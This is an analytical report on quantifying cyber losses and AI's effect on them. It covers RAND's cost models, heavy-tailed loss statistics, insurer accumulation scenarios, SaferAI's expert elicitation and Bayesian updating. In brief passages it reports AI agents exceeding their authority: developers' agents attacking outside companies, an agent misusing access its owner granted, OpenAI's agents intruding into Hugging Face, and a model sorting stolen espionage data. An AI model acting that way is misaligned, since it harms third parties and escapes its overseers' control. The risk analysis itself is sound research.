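Estimates of the world's total losses vary even more. RAND published one of the best-known studies in 2018, along with a calculator that lets users change the assumptions. As Dreyer (2018), in *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*, explains, it starts with the value that each industry in each country has at risk. It multiplies this value by the fraction that cyber incidents could affect, which gives the direct cost. It then uses data on trade between industries in more than 60 countries to estimate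 how far the disruption would spread. RAND ran three models with different inputs:

| RAND model | Main evidence | Direct cost | Total cost, including knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analysis of about 50 Dutch companies | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | The accounts of 4,447 listed companies, with the Dutch figures for the impact of attacks | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | About 900 recorded incidents from 2005 to 2015 | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

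RAND's highest estimate of the total cost is 28 times its lowest. In its summary, RAND gives the range as 1.1% to 32.4% of world GDP and warns that the results are "highly sensitive to input parameters". Schneier (2018), who had advised the project, reproduced the summary in *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*.

Lukosiute and colleagues explain why the upper figures are implausible as yearly losses. Models 1 and 2 don't include the probability of an attack, so they estimate potential rather than actual losses. Model 2 also counts every asset as vulnerable, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield. Model 3 takes the share of revenue that companies lost in incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and applies it to whole industries. These results may be useful for imagining a worst case, but they would be badly misleading as a baseline, because a 1% increase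 on RAND's highest figure would be $225 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Businesses' direct and response costs make up $200 billion, individuals' losses another $200 billion, and spending on defence $100 billion. The researchers prefer surveys of random samples to police reports because most victims never contact the police.

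For businesses, Lukosiute and colleagues begin with a 2025 British government survey. Of the firms surveyed, 43% had identified a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome. The harmed firms lost £8,260 on average from their worst incident. Multiplying these figures gives about $730 per firm, which Lukosiute and colleagues triple to allow for further incidents. They then scale the result up to the 1.4 million British firms with employees, the public sector and finally the world economy.

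The tripling is an acknowledged guess. If each affected firm lost money only from its worst incident, the worldwide total for businesses would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected firm reports in a year were as costly as the worst one, the total would be $1.2 trillion.

Lukosiute and colleagues' calculation of individuals' losses is inconsistent. It starts from an American survey of six types of crime that made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals in older FBI data. They list an updated share of 14% among their inputs, but the formula beside the result still uses 30%. With 14%, individuals' losses would be about $440 billion and the overall total about $740 billion, which is still within their 90% range.

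The size of total cyber losses affects how much uplift a threshold permits. If the baseline is $500 billion, AI would need to increase losses by only 0.2% to add $1 billion, or by 20% to add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think even a 20% increase could come from making existing crimes more efficient. But plausible estimates of the total span a factor of ten, so nobody could observe a rise of that size.

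Another weakness of the British survey is that fewer than 80 large businesses gave it financial data. It defines "large" as 250 employees or more, but some employers have over 100,000. The average could depend mostly on whether the sample includes one of these employers and whether that employer had large cyber losses that year.

### Heavy tails

Statisticians often describe losses like these with a Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss under consideration, the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is:

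P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 billion are about 32 times rarer than losses above $1 billion when α is 1.5, but only about eight times rarer when α is 0.9.

In an invented world, 10,000 incidents a year each cause a loss of more than $1 million, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution. Everything else depends on the exponent:

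| Tail exponent | Median loss | Average loss | Expected incidents a year above $1 billion | Expected incidents a year above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | $2.2 million | Infinite | 20 | 0.3 |

The typical incident is about the same size in all three rows, but the expected number of billion-dollar incidents varies by a factor of more than 60. The expected frequency of incidents above $100 billion ranges from one every 3,000 years or so to one every three years.

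An exponent of 1 or less gives an infinite average. No real loss can be infinite, since there is only so much to lose, so in practice the result means that the average of past losses keeps rising as more data come in. This happens because sooner or later an incident outweighs most of what came before.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that an analyst can avoid this by assuming a maximum loss or by making the tail thinner beyond some point. The expected loss then depends on the maximum chosen. With an exponent of 0.9 and a cap of $10 billion per incident, the invented world's expected loss is about $160 billion a year. With a cap of $1 trillion, it is about $310 billion. With an exponent of 1.5, both caps give about $30 billion. Expected annual loss is therefore a reasonable summary when the tail is moderate, but when the tail is very heavy it mostly reflects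 the chosen cap.

### What the fitted distributions show

Studies of real data disagree about whether the average breach size is finite. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) measured breaches by the number of people whose personal data was exposed and found an exponent of about 0.7, which implies an infinite average. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted a decade of American breaches with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution also produces occasional huge breaches, but its average is finite. The study found no increase in the size of breaches over the decade.

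The number of records exposed in a breach is an uncertain guide to its cost, because the cost per record usually falls as breaches get bigger. If total cost grew with the square root of the number of records, for instance, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records would become 1.4 for dollars, and the average loss would be finite.

Studies of financial losses have also found very heavy tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 from Eling and Wirfs (2019), who examined cyber incidents in a database of companies' operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used losses from 2008 to 2020 in the commercial Advisen database, which also supplied the data for RAND's third model. It found exponents below 1 in most business sectors and types of incident, and concluded that such heavy tails could make cyber risk uninsurable.

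By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a finite average loss. Differences between the databases probably explain much of the disagreement. Advisen contains incidents that became public or that companies had to disclose, so it over-represents expensive ones. A police force mostly hears from individuals and small firms, and could miss the largest losses.

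The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 estimated that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. This doesn't contradict Edwards and colleagues, who studied an earlier period and counted records instead of dollars. But if the estimate is right, an exponent fitted to data from before 2017 may no longer apply.

### Why past losses can't settle the exponent

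In the invented world, one year of complete records would be enough to tell the three exponents apart, because nobody could confuse 20 billion-dollar incidents with none. Real analysts have far less to work with. Small losses often follow a different pattern from large ones, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off u and use only the k losses above it. A standard method, the Hill estimator, then gives:

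α ≈ k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u)

The standard error of the estimated exponent α is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the cut-off. If an analyst has 50 such losses and estimates an exponent of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.53, which includes the exponents in all three rows of the table. Narrowing the interval to 1.1–1.3 would take more than 550 losses. The analyst could get more by lowering the cut-off, but would then be predicting extreme losses from ordinary incidents.

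*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts 24 major cyber events since 1998, a little under one a year. Suppose one attack a year causes more than $1 billion in losses. A Pareto distribution gives this rate if there are 10,000 incidents a year above $1 million and the exponent is 1.33, but also if there are 500 such incidents and the exponent is 0.9. A $100 billion attack would occur about once in 460 years in the first case and about once in 63 years in the second. Because so many victims keep quiet, nobody knows the number of incidents well enough to choose between the two cases, and a quarter-century without a $100 billion attack would be unsurprising in either.

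Even the recorded loss sizes are doubtful. The database draws on public estimates and insured losses, according to *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), a presentation about it. The two largest events relative to the economy are the computer worms SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004. According to The Loop, each caused losses above 0.3% of American GDP at the time, or roughly $35 billion or more. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security companies may inflate such figures for publicity. If the estimates for these two worms were several times too high, the tail of the loss distribution would look much heavier than it is.

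Data also can't prove that the average loss is infinite. The largest recorded loss is always finite, and a distribution that levels off just beyond it would fit equally well. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* makes this point even though it finds that infinite-average models fit many kinds of loss better overall.

### Losses that hit many firms at once

Most of these studies treat each loss as separate. Insurers worry more about accumulation, their word for many losses from one cause.

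In October 2025, an accidental software fault at Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, disrupted thousands of organizations for 15 hours, including Lloyds Banking Group and Britain's tax authority, according to Uddagiri in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. An attacker who could cause the same failure and obstruct the repair might keep those organizations offline for much longer.

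Since there have been few disasters of this kind, insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical ones. They choose a shared product, estimate how many firms depend on it and how many of those the attack would reach, and multiply the number reached by the length of the disruption and the daily cost per firm. Suppose 200,000 firms use a cloud provider and half have no alternative. If those 100,000 firms each lose $20,000 a day for three days, the total is $6 billion. If the disruption lasts 15 days, the total is $30 billion. Beazley, an insurer, has published a more detailed model for malicious software that also includes the attacker's route and how well security controls would work.

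Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has produced two well-known scenarios of this type with partners. In one, built with Cyence, hackers hide malicious code in a cloud provider's software, and the customers' systems crash a year later. The Express Tribune reports that estimated losses in this scenario average $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one.

University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes the other scenario, in which ransomware reaches 600,000 businesses within 24 hours. Firstpost's *Coordinated cyber attack could cause up to 193 billion worth of damage* puts the worst-case total at $193 billion. That averages about $320,000 per business, well below SaferAI's estimate for a single ransomware attack, so the scenario is catastrophic because it has so many victims.

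Insurers would pay between $10 billion and $27 billion of this, so at least 85% of the worst-case loss would be uninsured. Insurance data therefore greatly understate the harm that a threshold should count. Even the insured part would be hard for the industry to bear. Reuters reports that the global cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year, so a $27 billion payout would equal almost two years of premiums.

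Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, goes further and considers "extreme cyber accumulation" to be by definition too large for private companies to carry (Hinton, 2026). Because this is a definition, it doesn't show how large or likely such an event would be.

The scenarios don't include a likelihood either, and an analyst who adds one relies mostly on judgement. *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, notes that published scenarios are hard to compare because they use different methods and assumptions.

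Johansmeyer's figures suggest that the scenarios may be too pessimistic. According to War on the Rocks, he put the combined cost of four cyber events in 2023 and 2024 at $8 billion to $10 billion. They included the attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers around the world. Natural disasters cost $318 billion in 2024 alone. Companies can often restore software from backups within days, whereas a flooded town takes years to rebuild. This is a good reason to doubt the largest loss estimates, but the argument is weaker for attacks that damage machinery or destroy the backups. The loss figures also come from a period when few attackers had capable AI.

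### Whether AI makes each loss larger

AI could increase the loss per victim by helping criminals find a victim's most valuable information. Lukosiute and colleagues cite the Chinese espionage campaign in which Anthropic's model searched the stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value. An extortionist could use the same ability to find a firm's most damaging secrets or its bank balance, and set the ransom accordingly. The campaign shows that such help is possible, but nobody has measured how much it adds to an average ransom.

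AI could also increase the number of victims per flaw by helping attackers act sooner. Customers take days or weeks to install a fix after a software maker announces it, so more of them are vulnerable to an early attack. Uddagiri writes that skilled attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of their disclosure, partly because of AI tools.

Attacking sooner could make losses much larger. Suppose 100,000 firms run a vulnerable program and a tenth of those still unpatched install the patch each day. About 4,000 firms would still be exposed after 30 days, compared with 90,000 after one day. With the same damage per firm, the earlier attack would cause more than 20 times the total loss. If AI also helped firms patch faster, so that half of those still unpatched did so each day, 50,000 would be exposed after one day and about 3,000 after five. Large companies will probably get this benefit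 before small firms and hospitals do.

Ford (2026), in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*, argues that AI's main effect will be on this kind of shared loss. Ford is an executive at CyberCube, which sells insurers software for modelling such losses, so the company would benefit if insurers agreed. Business Standard's *AI poses new risks, makes assessment more complex* (2026) reported similar concerns from executives at a conference in India. Neither source offers data on losses.

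SaferAI's estimates give the idea limited support. Damage per attack contributed to the increase in risk in some of its nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities such as damage than about the probability of each step. Their models also cannot represent a single flaw that hits thousands of firms at once.

Insurers' current prices, however, suggest that they don't expect AI to cause much larger claims soon. Uddagiri reports that strong profits have increased competition, which has led to lower prices and broader terms across most of the market. But competition can push prices too low in any line of insurance, and policy limits protect insurers from the most extreme losses, which matter most for a $1 billion threshold.

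Reuters reports that insurers have relatively little historical data on AI-driven losses, and that the incidents in which AI developers' own agents attacked outside companies caused no reported damage. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, partly because an agent that misuses access its owner gave it may not currently count as an attacker.

*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND study of insurance policy documents, which found that most neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude losses from AI. Insurers that don't separate these losses in their policies may not separate them in their claims records either, which would delay data on whether AI makes attacks more expensive.

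## Expert judgement and its revision by new evidence

Records of past attacks date from when only older AI models were available, and tests of new models measure only what those models can do in a laboratory. To turn a test score into an estimate of yearly losses, experts currently have to judge how many more criminals would attack with the model's help and how much more often they would succeed.

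Experiments would be a better basis for these estimates than expert judgement. Researchers could give an AI model to one group of hackers, deny it to another, and compare how many in each group break into a test network. Murray and colleagues would prefer such evidence, but they point out that these experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible. Researchers could not, for example, recruit a leading state's best spies to attack a weapons contractor under controlled conditions. Experiments can also test only existing models, while a company planning its safeguards needs to know about the next one. The nuclear industry relies on expert estimates for a similar reason, because it has had too few serious accidents to calculate their frequency reliably.

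### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collected its estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions in rounds and see one another's answers between rounds.

Each expert first works alone, typically estimating how likely a gang with full access to an imagined AI model would be to succeed at one step of an attack. The model's ability is described by the hardest hacking task it can solve. Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten on that task and on easier ones, but usually failing on anything harder. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

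Suppose an expert's best guess is 60%, and she is 70% confident that the true value lies between 50% and 75%. Another expert might be 95% confident in the same bounds, so the analyst has to put their answers on a common scale. A simple way to turn the first expert's range into a 90% range is to multiply the distance from her best guess to each bound by 90/70, which gives 47% to 79%. SaferAI instead fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers. Under either method, experts choose their own level of confidence, which is supposed to make them less overconfident than if they had to give a 90% range directly.

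The experts then meet to explain their reasoning, share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. They don't have to agree. Each gives a second set of numbers, and the analyst combines these mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Hanea and others as evidence that the discussion makes answers more accurate.

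How experts' estimates are combined matters most for quantities with no upper limit. If eight experts think a new model would leave 12 gangs active and a ninth says 200, the average is about 33 but the median is 12. SaferAI gave its experts equal weight and kept the full spread of their answers, so one very high estimate can account for much of the average loss.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

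Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. The experts answer extra questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, they give a median, a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Jackson and colleagues list Cooke's method and IDEA among the suitable ways of gathering opinion for a cyber risk model.

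Over 20 such questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her range, nine in the lower part, nine in the upper part and one above it. The analyst compares the observed shares sᵢ in these four groups with the expected shares pᵢ (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) by calculating, for N questions:

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

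An invented expert whose ranges split the 20 true answers 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97. Another, with a split of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores 0.006, because eight true answers lie outside her ranges when only two should. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower and therefore more informative ranges. Even if the second expert's score for narrowness were twice the first's, she would receive only about 1% of the total weight.

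Suitable test questions are hard to find for cyber harm. An analyst could ask experts what share of British firms will report a breach in the next government survey, or how a forthcoming model will do in AISI's tests. But an expert who answers those well may be no better than her colleagues at judging how many people would take up ransomware if it became easier. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, but did not weight the experts by accuracy.

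### Two groups, two answers

SaferAI first tried the approach in a pilot. The organisers invited 20 experts from government, universities, think tanks and research laboratories, and seven stayed to the end. Two of the seven had misread the question, so the organisers excluded their answers.

The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in making and deploying malware after using phishing to get into a large company. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts then considered five Cybench puzzles in order of difficulty, each time assuming that the puzzle was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their estimate.

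The experts worked in two separate groups. The published answers to the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, show what the discussion did:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 40%, 55%, 60% | 32%, 35% | 18 points |
| After discussion | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 25 points |

Members of each group came to agree more with one another, even as the two groups moved further apart. Someone who saw only one group could easily have mistaken its agreement for accuracy.

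Murray and colleagues traced the gap to two lines of reasoning. Group A thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that success at neat, isolated puzzles is weak evidence of success at real malware development, which is messy. It also thought that few criminals know how to get good results from a model.

The groups disagreed about what the puzzle scores meant, so more scores would not have settled the dispute. Later evidence is more useful. Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, also completed an attack on a simulated company network. ARTEX packages AI agents in a free program, which probably reduces the skill an attacker needs to direct them. Both facts favour group A, although group B could fairly reply that the simulated network had no active defenders.

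The pilot's questions also caused problems. The experts wanted to know how strong the victim's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, and several had assumed different answers. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion, probably because of a misunderstanding. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because they knew the puzzles were getting harder.

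### Nine experts on ransomware

For its full study of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, working over weeks instead of minutes. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, led the discussion between the two rounds. Murray and colleagues calculate that ten factors with five test tasks each require 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and written reasons. To reduce the number of estimates, SaferAI did not ask how AI would affect steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

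Only about one in five of the experts approached agreed to take part, and they may not be typical. An expert who expects AI to transform cybercrime might be more willing to spend weeks on the question than one who expects little change. The spread of the nine answers is therefore a poor measure of the spread of opinion in the field.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about the probability of each step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities did not. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can raise its success rate by at most two-thirds, but an expert could predict ten times as many gangs. This is a problem for developers, because laboratory tests can measure success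 at a step much more directly than they can measure how many people will turn to crime.

The team also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with their colleagues. If an expert treats disagreement as a reason for doubt, her range should widen as her best guess moves away from the group's average. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some evidently adjusted their confidence while others hardly did.

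This is a weaker test than Cooke's because it scores experts against the group's average instead of the truth. An expert who correctly saw something her eight colleagues missed could score badly, while nine experts who shared a mistake could all score well.

Two experts gave unusual answers. One gave an estimate for the world with AI that was only a third of the baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty. That could be carelessness, but it would also be correct if she thought hacking ability had no effect on the factor she was estimating.

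### Simulated experts

The other eight scenarios use estimates from a language model simulating experts. Human experts and the simulated ones both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

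Smaller differences in several estimates can multiply into a tenfold gap like this one. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each 54% lower than the humans', their total would be about a tenth of the humans' (0.46³ ≈ 0.10), even if both groups gave the same probability for every step.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model with different job descriptions. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, although they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could. The humans' loss estimates became more heavy-tailed as the imagined AI improved, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern. A company that relied on the simulation could therefore be too confident about the risk from the most capable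 models.

SaferAI had tested the simulation before using it widely. Murray and colleagues report that it could estimate how hard a puzzle was and predicted more uplift from harder puzzles. Its estimates also changed sensibly when they varied the attacker's skill or the victim's defences. The estimates were close to those of one of the two groups in the pilot, and Murray and colleagues describe them as consistent with those of the more conservative human experts. The estimates for eight of the nine scenarios may therefore favour one side of a disagreement that the experts did not resolve.

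None of these checks compares an estimate with a true value. The close match on probabilities shows that a language model can reproduce expert opinion with little effort, which is useful only if the opinion is sound. The gap on quantities doesn't show that the humans were more accurate. Nobody knows how many gangs would exist if criminals had an AI system of a given ability, so either set of estimates could be nearer the truth, and both could be far from it.

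### Forecasts that events can settle

Forecasts of public events offer a better check on expert judgement. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, and two did. A single miss is weak evidence of poor judgement, because predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong about one time in ten. But AISI also kept raising its forecasts of cyber progress during the year and still found them too low, which suggests a bias towards underestimating progress.

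AISI's forecasts were about ability. Forecasts of harm are harder to settle, partly because two forecasters can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which losses to attribute to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, an anonymous participant argued that attacks involving AI already cause far more than $20 billion of damage a year, the level that the participant gave for a catastrophic economic impact. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, damage would reach that level if AI played some part in only 4% of the losses. The losses that would not have happened without AI could be much smaller.

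The comment is one person's opinion. The study was about which risks deserve priority, so it does not show how well experts predict losses. To measure this, a forecasting panel needs questions that name a source and a date, such as whether the FBI's report for 2027 will record more than a stated sum in ransomware losses. The organisers can then score each answer, commonly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters with lower averages over many questions are more accurate.

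Such a panel could build a track record on common crimes fairly quickly, but it would learn very little about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack at 1% and another puts it at 5%. A year without such an attack is almost equally likely on both views (99% and 95%). Even if the true rate stayed the same, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by 20 to one only after more than 70 consecutive years without an attack.

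### One broad question or many narrow ones

Experts could also estimate the yearly loss directly, without the separate steps. In a 2026 online discussion, the commenter who objected to SaferAI's multiplication of factors argued that direct estimates would be better. An expert who has seen a new model at work knows far more about it than she could learn from two benchmark scores. She can also allow for reactions that the risk model leaves out, such as governments intervening once losses become very high, or companies using the same AI to find flaws in their own software.

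The commenter was unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Asking only about the steps and then multiplying the answers hides that disagreement and relies on a formula that most of the experts might reject.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that such questions make it less likely that each expert will imagine a different scenario. The researchers also cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. They conceded that these studies were old and might not apply to AI, and that the multiplication might cancel out any gain from easier questions.

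Whether it does depends largely on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a loss estimate is the product of ten factors, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten factors are too high by 1.5 times, the total is too high by a factor of nearly 58. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of five would be less accurate than the first total and far more accurate than the second. The pilot suggests that shared errors are a real danger, because an expert's view of what puzzle scores mean could bias all her answers in the same direction.

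Narrow questions are easier to justify when the aim is to find out why people disagree. In the pilot, a question about one step showed that the groups disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks. A question about the total loss would probably not have shown this. A company choosing safeguards also needs to know which factor drives the loss.

An analyst can ask experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total harm. If the step estimates multiply to $100 million but the same experts directly estimate $1 billion, the analyst can ask them what the calculation leaves out. SaferAI wants to make this comparison but has lacked the time and money.

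### Keeping the estimates in a Bayesian network

Expert estimates start to become outdated as soon as a new model or a new kind of attack appears. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping them in a Bayesian network, so that a change in one variable updates all the others. In their phishing example, the variables include the AI's command of language and the company's email filtering, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

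A smaller network with invented numbers shows how this works. The chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on two things:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing email | 2% | 30% |
| Clumsy email | 0.5% | 8% |

If 60% of the emails are convincing and 70% of companies have strong filters, the overall chance is 7.3%. If a new AI model makes 90% of the emails convincing, the chance rises to 9.6%. If 90% of companies then have strong filters, it falls to 4.4%.

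Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. With the original numbers, the probability that a given company has a weak filter is 30% before the attack and 87% once one of its employees is known to have opened a malicious email.

Jackson and colleagues would estimate the probabilities from test results, crime statistics and staff surveys, and use expert opinion where these are missing. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert puts the click rate for a new kind of email at 10%, and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 emails, or two clicks in 20. If a trial then finds 30 clicks in 100 emails, the combined estimate is 32 in 120, or 27%. If the expert had been more confident and the estimate had been given the weight of 200 emails, the combined estimate would be 50 in 300, or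 17%.

This gives a confident expert a lot of influence, and SaferAI's study suggests that confidence is an unreliable guide. Some of its experts barely widened their ranges when their estimates were far from their colleagues'. Where suitable test questions exist, it would be safer to weight experts by their accuracy on those questions, as Cooke's method does.

The Berkeley paper lists other limits, including scarce data, the risk that security companies exaggerate threats, and the treatment of each step as either a success or a failure. Someone also has to keep reviewing the network's structure as well as its numbers. Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning a test result into a probability, so their proposal still depends on experts to make that conversion. They have explored only small, illustrative networks. For a larger network, one check they propose is whether it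 would have predicted incidents such as the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025.

They also argue that Bayesian networks handle scarce data better than Monte Carlo simulations, which typically need historical records. This contrast is overstated, since SaferAI ran a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network and used expert estimates to fill the gaps. Both methods rely on expert opinion when data are scarce. The network's advantage is that it shows how those opinions are connected and what else should change when one of them is revised.

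SaferAI's network can do less than the phishing example because its experts supplied only the probabilities needed to calculate the overall success rate. An analyst can't use it to work out how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Entering a new AI model's test scores updates the information about the model, but not the experts' view of what a score means.

### Working through an update

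Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such a view. Let U be the claim that a new model gives attackers material uplift, and let E be a positive test result, such as a successful attack on a simulated network. The probability of U after the test is:

P(U | E) = P(E | U) P(U) / [P(E | U) P(U) + P(E | not U) P(not U)]

"Material" needs a definition, such as raising yearly losses by at least 20%, or two analysts could be updating different claims. Suppose a positive result has a probability of 0.8 if the model gives material uplift and 0.3 if it doesn't, since a model can do well in a simulation and still be of little use to criminals. An analyst who thought beforehand that the probability of material uplift was 0.2 would calculate:

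(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

The answer depends heavily on the probability before the test, known as the prior:

| Prior | After a negative result | After a positive result | After three independent positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, whatever the prior. The analysts with the lowest and highest priors start 45 percentage points apart and are 60 points apart after one positive result. They would need six independent positive results to come within five points of each other.

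Independent results are hard to get. Three simulated networks from the same laboratory might all lack security staff, and a model could pass all three tests for that reason. The second and third results would then add little, and the analyst with a prior of 0.2 should stay close to 0.40 instead of moving to 0.83.

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 are also judgements, and experts can disagree about them as much as about the prior. An expert who shared group A's view of hacking tests might think that a model of little use to criminals would pass only 10% of the time, while one who shared group B's view might say 70%. If both start with a prior of 0.2 and accept the figure of 0.8, the same positive result raises the first expert's estimate to 0.67 and the second's to only 0.22.

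More tests of the same kind would at first drive the experts further apart. To resolve their disagreement, they need to know how earlier models that passed or failed the test went on to affect crime. If three out of ten models that proved little use to criminals had passed, that would support the estimate of 0.3 for the chance that such a model passes. But ten models would be too few for a precise estimate, and the next model might differ from all of them.

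### Errors that updating leaves in place

Updating works best when new evidence arrives often and bears directly on the estimate. A few months of data can correct a poor guess about click rates or about how quickly attackers exploit a newly announced flaw. Evidence about a $10 billion attack arrives so rarely that the updated estimate will stay close to the prior for many years. An analyst with no good reason to choose one prior over another may do better to keep a set of priors and update each one.

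New evidence can also make an estimate worse if the analyst misreads it. A fall in reported attacks would lower the estimated risk, but reports might have fallen because fewer victims were going to the police. A network can allow for this only if it includes the share of victims who report, and someone has to estimate that share too.

Updating also cannot add a possibility that the experts left out. Under Bayes' theorem, a claim with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. SaferAI's scenarios do not include attacks that no criminal ordered, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In a network built from these scenarios, higher test scores would have raised the estimates for ransomware and fraud but left the probability of such an intrusion at zero. Someone would have had to add the new kind of event to the network and ask experts how likely it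 was to happen again.

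## Deciding whether an uncertain estimate exceeds a threshold

In an invented example, a regulator says that a new AI model may add no more than 0.01 attacks a year that each cost over $1 billion, or one per century. An analyst estimates that the model would add 0.003 such attacks a year, with a 90% range of 0.0003 to 0.03. A colleague has the same best guess but is less certain, and gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.09. Both describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution. Whether the model passes depends on which number the regulator takes from it:

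| | Narrow estimate | Wide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.003 (passes) | 0.003 (passes) |
| Mean | 0.008 (passes) | 0.025 (fails) |
| 95th percentile | 0.03 (fails) | 0.09 (fails) |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.01 | 20% | 28% |

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. σ is 1.40 for the narrow estimate and 2.07 for the wide one, so the multipliers are 2.7 and 8.5. The mean of the wide estimate exceeds the threshold because the colleague knows less about the model, even though she has no evidence that it is more dangerous.

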